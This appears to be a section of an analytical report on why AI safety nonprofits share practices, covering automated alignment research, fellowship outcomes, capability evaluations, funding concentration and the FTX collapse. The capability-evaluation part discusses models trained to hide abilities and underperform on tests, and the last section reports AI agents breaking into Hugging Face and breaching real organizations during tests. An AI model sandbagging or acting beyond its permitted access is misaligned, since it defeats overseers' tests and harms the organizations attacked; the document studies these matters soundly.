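Smith and colleagues' team cut back its basic research on sparse autoencoders because of these and similar results, though its own experiment alone would not have been enough to change its direction. The team also guessed that the field had put too much effort into them. We would expect a cutback like this if results decide which methods survive. But the team works for a large company and doesn't depend on grants, so its decision is weak evidence of whether competition for grants would push a nonprofit to do the same. The researchers who carried on are not necessarily conformists either, since the argument about discovery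 is reasonable.

### Experienced researchers against automated search

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how well experienced people can pick a good method in advance. They chose ten common faults in AI models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), and scored training methods by how much they reduced each fault on several benchmarks. Teams of five AI agents searched for better methods for up to 48 hours and saw the score of each attempt. In addition, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. These researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score.

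The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven faults. On average, the agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours. On three faults, every human idea either scored zero or damaged the model's general abilities.

The scoring was harsh, though, because Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean. This multiplies the results, so a method that removed 40% of the problem on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero. Unlike the humans, the agents could see this and adjust.

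The agents also had many more chances to be lucky. For each fault, Chen and colleagues compared the best of roughly 150 AI methods with the best of about four human ideas. If all the methods were equally good and their scores differed only through random measurement error, the best of 150 would on average score about 2.6 standard deviations too high, and the best of four about 1. Luck can't explain everything, because the winning AI methods also reduced the faults on a benchmark the agents never saw. But the comparison with humans used the benchmarks on which the agents had been trying to improve their scores.

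The experiment supports the conclusion that trying many methods and keeping the one that scores best works better than choosing one promising idea in advance, at least when a score is available within an hour or so. It does not establish the broader claim that AI agents are better researchers. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to judge, which includes much of what AI safety nonprofits do.

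The agents also became alike, although they had no funders to please or reputations to protect. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, and on power-seeking, 95% did. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature. On two faults, the agents switched to a different approach once it scored better. This resembles competitive isomorphism, with a scoreboard in place of a market. But the agents were all copies of one AI model and had read the same survey of earlier research, so they shared a background, much like graduates of the same fellowship.

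Copying seems to have helped the agents. When Chen and colleagues stopped them from reading each other's results on sycophancy, the best score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, though the researchers ran each version only once. Directors who copy a research agenda can't expect the same benefit, because they have no scores showing which agendas work best.

### Mentorship fellowships

Most fellowships can report where their alumni went. The share working in AI safety or security is over 80% for MATS, 90% for LASR Labs, and 70% for the Talos Fellowship (58 of 83). But the programs pick the applicants most likely to succeed anyway, so these figures don't show how much the programs helped.

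*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) reviews what 17 fellowships and training programs had published about their results. None had compared its participants with anyone else. Those that discussed what would have happened without the program relied on participants' own answers. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims.

MATS publishes more evidence than most programs. In its 2024 survey, 78% of the alumni who responded said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without the program. "Possibly" is weak evidence, and only 46% of alumni responded. Depending on how the others would have answered, the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36% to 90%. In the same survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters points out that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered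 the field anyway.

Newer data have the same problem. According to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, which uses a 2025 survey of 123 alumni, successful alumni were more likely to answer. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay's dataset of more than 600 alumni from several programs, covers only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn and relies partly on subjective judgments about who works in AI safety.

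Suppose 80 of 100 fellows work in AI safety two years later, and so do 60 of 100 similar applicants who just missed a place. The program would then account for about 20 of the 80. If employers would have filled 15 of those 20 jobs with someone equally good, the field has gained only five researchers. No program in the audit had published evidence on how many fellows would have entered the field anyway, or on how many of their jobs would have gone to someone equally good.

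The second adjustment could be large. Thomas-Walters cites Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programs in 2026. The field had an estimated 1,100 staff in 2025, and few of the jobs in the 2026 hiring snapshot were open to beginners. Some fellows will attend several programs or return to university, but many of the rest will compete for the same few jobs.

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing fellows who barely got in with applicants who barely missed out, similar to comparing grant applicants on either side of a funding line. The programs already have the applicants' scores, and public profiles would show who was working in AI safety 18 months later. Scores near the cutoff seem to be mostly noise. A senior researcher who reviewed early assessments of 60 junior researchers found that one of the two who had done best had first been rated "below average".

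A commenter from ML4Good, which runs training camps, objected that a program with 15 places may exist mainly for its best three participants, and that we would learn nothing about them from the comparison. When another commenter raised a similar worry, Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points are plausible, but there are no data to test them. ML4Good published its own impact assessment in response to the audit and plans to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

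Ryan Kidd of MATS opposed a more demanding test, in which the program would choose at random among its best applicants. Mentors are volunteers who pick their own fellows, and he thought a worse match could waste the time of scarce researchers. He also said that MATS mainly aims to get people into the field faster, and that Coefficient Giving has evaluated the program in detail but hasn't published the results. Better evidence may therefore exist, but outsiders can't check it.

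Fellowships might also be useful even if they taught nothing, because employers can treat admission as a sign of ability. In that case, a good entrance exam alone might identify able candidates for much less money.

Fellowships probably help some people. According to *MATS alumni impact analysis*, a report on the 2024 survey, one respondent said that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, wouldn't exist without MATS. Fellows also produce serious research. The lead researchers on AuditBench, on the study of automated researchers, and on the study of audit realism were all in Anthropic's fellowship, though they might have done similar work as employees or graduate students. The published evidence doesn't support the claim that fellowships work on average, or that they work better than the alternatives.

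### Capability evaluations

A capability evaluation measures what an AI model can do, such as carry out a cyberattack, whereas an alignment audit looks at what it tends to do. Taylor and colleagues say evaluations of dangerous capabilities are widely used to trigger safety plans, citing Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the UK government's AI institute. Under such a plan, a developer promises stronger safeguards if a model turns out to have certain capabilities.

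The adoption of evaluations by three companies is the closest thing to a market test for any of the practices discussed here. The companies employ people who understand the tests, and they could presumably stop using uninformative ones. But evaluations also reassure governments and customers, even if nobody at the company acts on the results, and a company may run them because its competitors do. The three companies therefore didn't necessarily decide independently that evaluations are useful.

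A company's use of a safety test would be better evidence that the test is useful if the company gave something up as a result. A company that delayed a profitable model because of a bad result would be showing that it took the test seriously. So would one that kept testing models it had no plans to release, when no outsider would know. Signing up to a safety plan shows much less, because the plan may never require anything the company wasn't going to do anyway.

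Checking whether a test works is another good sign. An organization that wanted only to look responsible would have little reason to find out whether its audits could catch a saboteur, as Anthropic did, and even less reason to publish a game that the investigators lost, as the UK institute did. Concern for reputation could explain why Anthropic published its result, which made it look good, but is a less natural explanation for why the UK institute published its game.

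Capability evaluations are better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. A model that fails a difficult hacking task may lack the skill, may have misunderstood what the testers wanted, or may be hiding what it can do. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct example restored the full performance of every model that had learned to underperform, while better prompts did so unreliably. The same training sometimes raised the scores of honest models, so an ordinary test can underestimate a model that isn't hiding anything.

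The evidence supports using evaluations to find abilities that a model displays under test, but not to rule out abilities it doesn't display. Training on an example was better than prompting at getting a model to show what it can do, at least with these artificial models. Finding out whether evaluations also lead to safer decisions would require records of what companies planned to do before they saw the results and what they did afterwards.

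Evidence that companies find evaluations useful wouldn't show that companies need nonprofits to run them. Anthropic built its own auditing agents and used them on Claude 4. If other companies do the same, evaluations could keep spreading while the nonprofits that specialize in them lose work.

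## Why did AI safety nonprofits adopt the practices they share?

AI safety nonprofits probably adopted their shared practices for several reasons. The best-supported one is that AI itself changed. Companies, universities and governments with other sources of money moved to the same research subjects, which supports this explanation. Funders' influence is easier to see in which projects could start and how large they could be than in the choice of research subjects. The reasons are hard to separate because few nonprofits have published dated accounts of why they changed course, and the best documented one gave two rather different accounts within about six months.

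### Leicht's argument

Anton Leicht argues in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* that AI safety policy organizations are alike because they came from the same few funders and talent pipelines. In his account, the movement began with a small group from the rationalist community and from effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The group agreed that AI would advance quickly and could be very dangerous, an unusual view in 2021.

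AI safety nonprofits got their money from a few funders, mainly Open Philanthropy and for a time FTX, which had similar ideas of what a good organization looks like. Recruits came mostly from leading English-speaking universities, often encouraged by groups such as the career advice charity 80,000 Hours. The movement's leaders knew each other well and decided which ideas to pursue, and most other people deferred to them. When a way of setting up an organization succeeded in one place, people elsewhere quickly copied it.

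AI safety nonprofits usually do some research, publicize it, and meet with policymakers. Leicht thinks concern about AI risk leaves room for much more variety. For instance, a Christian conservative group could talk about protecting creation, a left-wing group could talk about the power of technology companies, and other groups could work only on AI agents. He sees very few organizations like these.

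His account contains all three institutional pressures: coercive from the funders, normative from the talent routes, and mimetic from the copied setups. But he says people copied setups that had succeeded, which the competitive explanation also predicts.

The best argument against Leicht comes from the history he recounts. The founders already agreed with each other, so their organizations may have been alike before any funder saw them. The early funders shared many of the founders' beliefs, and those beliefs could explain both the grants and the resemblance. Leicht himself says only that funders' influence may well have contributed. He gives no count of organizations, and he allows that they may vary more than outsiders can see.

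Combining research and advocacy in one organization may also have been a good choice at the time. Leicht thinks this works well when hardly anyone knows about an issue, as was once true of AI safety, and badly once the issue becomes a political fight. If he's right, organizations adopted the practice because it worked, and the institutional explanation is needed only for those that keep it now that it doesn't. An organization that paid attention to results would presumably separate its research from its advocacy, or drop one. Advocacy groups did become more common, but mostly because new ones opened, and the change may be unrelated to the problem Leicht describes.

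His argument also fits technical research less well. The public list of technical organizations became more varied between 2020 and 2025, even though one funder remained far larger than the rest. He could still be right about policy groups, which are his subject. To find out, we'd need to know what their founders believed and planned before they had funding.

### How concentrated is the funding?

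One funder was extremely dominant in 2025, though its dominance seems to be easing. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compiled estimates for the main sources of grants.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
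| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| All others listed | about $30 million | about $50 million |

Coefficient Giving's share falls from nearly three quarters to a little over half. The effective number of funders, calculated like the effective number of research agendas, rises from about 1.8 to 2.6. These figures are rough because the bulletin counts some money twice when one funder gives through another. Its 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving also includes only public grants, and its 2026 estimate for Longview is double what the group added in the first half of the year.

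Coefficient Giving has told other donors that the field's funding is too concentrated and that they could correct its blind spots. It added that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money from any one source. Some therefore accept money from its main donors only when another funder roughly matches it, which gives a second funder more influence than the funding totals suggest.

If dependence on one funder made nonprofits alike, those that take the new money should become less alike over the next few years. But the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so a nonprofit may be no freer to choose its agenda with the foundation's money than with Coefficient Giving's.

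### What happened after FTX collapsed?

FTX's charity, the Future Fund, chose grants differently. Its main aim for 2022, according to its first public update, was to test new ways of giving money away, including a program that let outsiders recommend grants. Linch Zhang, one of those outsiders, recommended 16 grants to 10 people and groups, according to Rethink Priorities (2022). *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* reported that the fund had earmarked $30 million for AI safety. The fund's collapse in November 2022 therefore removed both money and a group of people whose judgment may have differed from Open Philanthropy's.

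Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* invited stranded grantees to apply if they worked on AI risk, biosecurity or building the longtermist community (people concerned with humanity's long-term future). Open Philanthropy would judge them by its usual standard, with some allowance for stability.

That standard was also rising. In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, Holden Karnofsky (2023) described how Open Philanthropy had ranked 18 months of its own past grants and some from FTX's funders, then chosen a new cutoff. About 40% of its own spending on these areas would still have qualified, and another 30% would have under some conditions. Karnofsky expected total spending to stay level or rise because there were now more good projects.

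So a former FTX grantee had a clear reason to move toward Open Philanthropy's priorities, but not all of them needed to. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had received $1.25 million from FTX and hadn't spent most of it. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC announced that it would set the money aside to return it, and that other supporters were happy to cover the shortfall. Some individuals may have left their projects instead. Open Philanthropy gave $753,162 for the career transitions of former Future Fund grantees. If many of them had been working on unusual projects, the range of work in the field would have narrowed without any organization changing its agenda.

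The best documented change happened in a small team that Zhang led at Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit. In 2022, the team looked for "megaprojects" that could spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on reducing the risk of human extinction. It investigated air disinfection, nanotechnology and shelters in which people might survive a catastrophe. In 2023, the team gave up on megaprojects, and that June it decided to help launch only AI projects for the rest of the year.

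The team's own statements don't settle whether it fell in line with the remaining funder, as the dates alone might suggest. Rethink Priorities (2023) attributed the end of megaprojects to the loss of funding after FTX. But Zhang had written a few months earlier that the team had already moved to smaller projects before the crash, because good ones were easier to find and because of its members' preferences. Both accounts may be partly true, if the strategy document recorded a change the team had already made. If the team stopped planning $100 million projects because nobody could fund them, it was responding to a lack of money rather than conforming to anyone's idea of what is proper.

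The team gave other reasons for moving to AI. Most of the promising projects it had found concerned AI, some of them had recently become more tractable, and specializing would build expertise. Open Philanthropy was still funding biosecurity, so the team didn't have to drop everything except AI to please it. However, the strategy was also addressed to potential funders, and the team said that a lack of money was the main limit on its hiring, so it had some reason to present its choices in the best light. A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Rethink Priorities General Support 2024* (2024) recorded a $2.1 million grant covering this team's program and several others.

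Zhang's view of shelters shows how hard it is to separate the effects of reduced funding from those of expectations about AI. He thought building shelters no longer met the field's funding standard, partly because he expected advanced AI relatively soon and partly because longtermists had about a quarter of the money he'd once assumed. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, so any comparison of agendas before and after November 2022 mixes the effects of the two events.

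The FTX collapse is good evidence that the supply of money limited the size of this team's projects. It is only weak evidence that funders' priorities changed research agendas, because the team gave other reasons and was relying on money from other sources. A better test would record what every former FTX grantee, and similar nonprofits that never had FTX money, worked on in 2021 and 2024. Open Philanthropy's ranking would help, since it would show which projects the remaining funder considered marginal. The heads of Rethink Priorities and of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, replied to Karnofsky that they would be happy to have their own rankings published.

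### Did funders' lists of topics come first?

Open Philanthropy's published calls for proposals seem to have come after the trends they supported. In its review of 2022, Open Philanthropy (2023) reported that one of its open calls had funded alignment projects working with deep learning systems, the kind of neural network behind today's AI models. But the field had already started moving from abstract theory to experiments on neural networks around 2020.

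In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy asked for research on the risk that AI systems might pursue goals nobody gave them. Interpretability was already popular at machine learning conferences and among new organizations, so the call can't have started that trend, though it may have helped to keep it going.

This order of events doesn't rule out an earlier influence. Open Philanthropy was making AI safety grants long before either call, and its staff discuss plans with applicants in private. A published list may contain preferences that regular grantees already knew. The influence could also run the other way, if grantmakers put a topic on the list because researchers they respected had been recommending it for years.

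A comment on Karnofsky's post is more direct evidence that founders pay attention to a funder's preferences. The commenter, who had experience with an organization that helps people start charities, wanted Open Philanthropy to publish its full ranking of grants so that founders could design projects that fit its goals better. The commenter was also more hesitant to start organizations that would need its money because they didn't know what standard a grant had to meet. Another commenter replied that founders could already learn a lot from Open Philanthropy's published grants.

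In this example, the funder shapes the field before anyone applies, without giving an order. This fits the institutional explanation, but also the competitive one if the funder's goals are a good guide to useful work. The example is also one person's opinion about starting new projects, so it offers little evidence of why existing nonprofits kept or changed their agendas.

Overall, the calls slightly support the view that funders followed the field, and don't support the view that funders set its direction by announcing topics. We can't tell from the calls alone how much they increased work on the listed topics. To estimate that, we'd need yearly counts of work on those topics and on similar topics that just missed the list, among both funded and rejected applicants. If work on both sets of topics grew at the same rate after a call, the call probably made little difference.

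### Do companies and governments share these practices?

Several of the common practices also exist in organizations that don't depend on grants. Anthropic runs a fellowship and Goodfire sells interpretability work. The UK government's AI Security Institute evaluates AI models, as do the companies that build them. Pressure from foundations can't explain why the British government pays for evaluations.

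These organizations have ties to the nonprofits' funders, though. Anthropic received $500 million from FTX. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter article, reports that Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led a $124 million investment in the company in 2021, and that Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. Public money can also overlap with the foundations' money, since the US National Science Foundation ran its $10.9 million AI safety program in partnership with Open Philanthropy.

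Customers and investors do seem to pull some organizations in other directions. Ought (2023) said it turned its research assistant, Elicit, into a company because a company could raise money and grow. It also thought the shares it received made the deal prudent for the nonprofit. Ought had three outsiders with no stake in the company decide whether to sell. One was Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, so people from the grant-funded field still helped decide how Elicit left it.

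The UK institute is the best comparison because taxpayers fund it and ministers can use its results. A government has a practical reason to test whether a new model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. The spread of evaluations to governments is therefore moderate evidence against the idea that nonprofits run them only to please a funder. The evidence is weaker for fellowships and interpretability, because the best comparisons there are companies with close ties to the field.

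Shared training could still explain the practice. If the institute hired its evaluators from the same few nonprofits and companies, those evaluators may have brought the practice with them. We could check hiring records to see whether the institute began testing models before or after they arrived. We'd also want to know which practices are common among nonprofits but absent elsewhere, because those are the most likely to depend on grantmakers.

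### How did the exceptions pay their way?

Nonprofits that left the common agendas usually had a source of money other than the largest funder. The best-known example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which turned to communications and policy in 2024, saying that technical work was very unlikely to succeed in time. In 2021, MIRI had announced a gift of about $15.6 million in cryptocurrency from an anonymous donor, with annual spending limits. With that money in reserve, it probably didn't need to persuade a grantmaker before changing its focus.

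MIRI's new direction also had sympathetic donors. According to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Tallinn's priorities include speed limits on AI development, off-switches and committees with veto power. A group that campaigns for such restrictions is close to what he wants, though it is unusual by another funder's standards.

Lightcone Infrastructure lost support from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Pollock quotes Lightcone's explanation in *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*. Lightcone believed that Open Philanthropy was avoiding grants that might damage Moskovitz's reputation. It also said that Open Philanthropy could direct Good Ventures' money to almost no group that worked on building the rationalist community, even if that was a small part of the group's work and the case for the rest was strong.

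If Lightcone's account is accurate, this is the clearest example here of a funder selecting for legitimacy rather than results. But Lightcone had lost money and had reason to feel wronged, and Good Ventures explained little of its reasoning in its public statement. The episode is also evidence only that the pressure existed. To show that it made other nonprofits more alike, we'd have to find some that dropped community work to keep their grants.

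The relationship with Moskovitz had apparently resumed by 2026, when Lightcone's founder announced a new grant program, Lightcone Commons, with initial money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that METR's donors now include the Pew Charitable Trusts and several foundations outside the usual network. But METR still evaluates the capabilities of AI models, as many other organizations do. So independence from the largest funder may allow a nonprofit to differ from its peers, but doesn't by itself make it do so. METR also relies on AI companies for access to their unreleased models, which gives it a reason to stay with work the companies accept.

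A single year's income can make a nonprofit look more independent of its funders than it is. According to the same article, Redwood Research, which had received about $25 million from Open Philanthropy, took in $10 million in 2023 and only $22,060 in 2024. It still spent $2.9 million in 2024, mostly out of savings. The article isn't fully reliable, since it gives $336 million both as Coefficient Giving's total for AI safety since 2017 and as its total for all causes since 2011, but anyone can check Redwood's figures against its tax filing.

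People who wanted to do something different and couldn't afford it are much harder to find. One of them, the founder of Coordinal Research, published an account of its failure in May 2026. He wrote that when raising money for AI safety, there is "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them." Coefficient Giving had turned down his request for $1 million. But the large AI companies, which were better equipped, had also released features similar to his safety tools, and that would have hurt his project even if he had received the grant.

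These cases moderately support the view that an unusual agenda needs an unusual source of money. The agenda may also influence the source of money, because people with unusual plans have good reason to look for unusual donors. Grant applications that nonprofits changed or withdrew after talking to a funder would be much better evidence, but almost none are public.

### Did AI itself change everyone's plans?

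Before about 2020, no language model was capable enough to be worth testing for deception or hacking skills. Once such models existed, many people who cared about AI risk would have wanted to study them, whatever their funders thought. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, an earlier edition of the field's annual survey, says that the active research agendas had "changed completely" in the five years since one of its compilers arrived.

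Policy work changed as well. In June 2023, three months after OpenAI released GPT-4, *RP's AI Governance and Strategy Team* (2023) listed the Rethink Priorities team's four lines of work: the computing power used for AI, China, the conduct of AI companies, and US regulation. The team now concentrated on short reports and briefings that it could finish quickly. This plan would make sense if the team expected governments to want advice soon, but it might also appeal to a funder interested in policy influence.

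The best evidence that AI itself was a shared cause of these practices comes from outside the nonprofits. Safety papers at the large machine learning conferences also moved toward interpretability. Most of them have no visible link to AI safety organizations or their funders, so a grantmaker's preferences can't easily explain what all those academics chose to study. But the academics may have been following the field's best-known researchers, some of whom work at companies and nonprofits that those funders supported.

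Changes in AI explain which subjects nonprofits study much better than which methods they use. The arrival of language models explains why many teams wanted to understand them, but not why so many of those teams tried sparse autoencoders, even though simpler tools often did as well. It also doesn't explain why nonprofits train newcomers through fellowships rather than, say, ordinary apprenticeships. MIRI saw the same advances as everyone else, but concluded that it should mostly stop doing technical research.

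A change in AI can also work through competitive or institutional isomorphism. A director might move to language models because the old research had stopped producing anything useful, which is close to competitive isomorphism, or because she thought a serious organization could no longer ignore them, which is closer to institutional isomorphism. The move would happen at the same time in both cases, so we couldn't use the dates to tell which explanation was right. The shared-cause account has more support than any other as an explanation of why nonprofits study the same subjects, but it would be much stronger if we knew how directors had compared the alternatives.

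### The agent incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests. The whole field, including nonprofits with very different funders, learned of these events within a few weeks, so they are a useful example of a shared shock.

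METR and Redwood both published reports on the Hugging Face attack within weeks. They were already studying what AI agents might do without permission, so the reports are stronger evidence of existing skills than of a change in direction. Two or three months is very little time for a nonprofit to hire people or finish a project on a new subject. Nobody seems to have compared nonprofits' agendas before and after the disclosures in print, so the incidents don't yet support one explanation over the other.

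Two grant programs could provide an early comparison. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 rounds closed between April and July, so its applicants wrote most of their proposals before they could have known about the incidents. Lightcone Commons, which uses the same process to choose grants, accepted applications until August 23 and expects to announce its recommendations on October 23. If proposals about containing AI agents are much more common among the Lightcone Commons applications, people probably changed their plans quickly. However, the two programs may attract different applicants, since Lightcone Commons promises a quicker application. The comparison would also need to include rejected proposals, because the winners alone would show what the evaluators wanted.

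If nonprofits with unrelated funders start similar work on containing agents before any funder announces money for it, the incidents are a more likely cause than a funder's wishes. The nonprofits could still be copying whichever one started first, though.

New funding also makes it harder to tell why nonprofits adopt a practice. By the bulletin's estimates, AI safety grants will roughly triple in 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation will go from giving nothing to being the third-largest funder. The foundation's listed interests include cybersecurity and the safety of AI models. A nonprofit that starts working on rogue agents late in the year might be responding to the attack on Hugging Face or to the prospect of funding from the foundation.

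Researchers may also be able to use the incidents to test one of Leicht's predictions. He suggested that an organization could specialize early in a risk such as AI agents or cyberattacks, and become the first place policymakers turn if that risk grew. If groups that specialized before July now gain staff and money faster than the generalists, competition will have rewarded being different. Researchers would have to identify the specialists from documents written before July, because after a widely reported attack many organizations will describe their old work as research on rogue agents.
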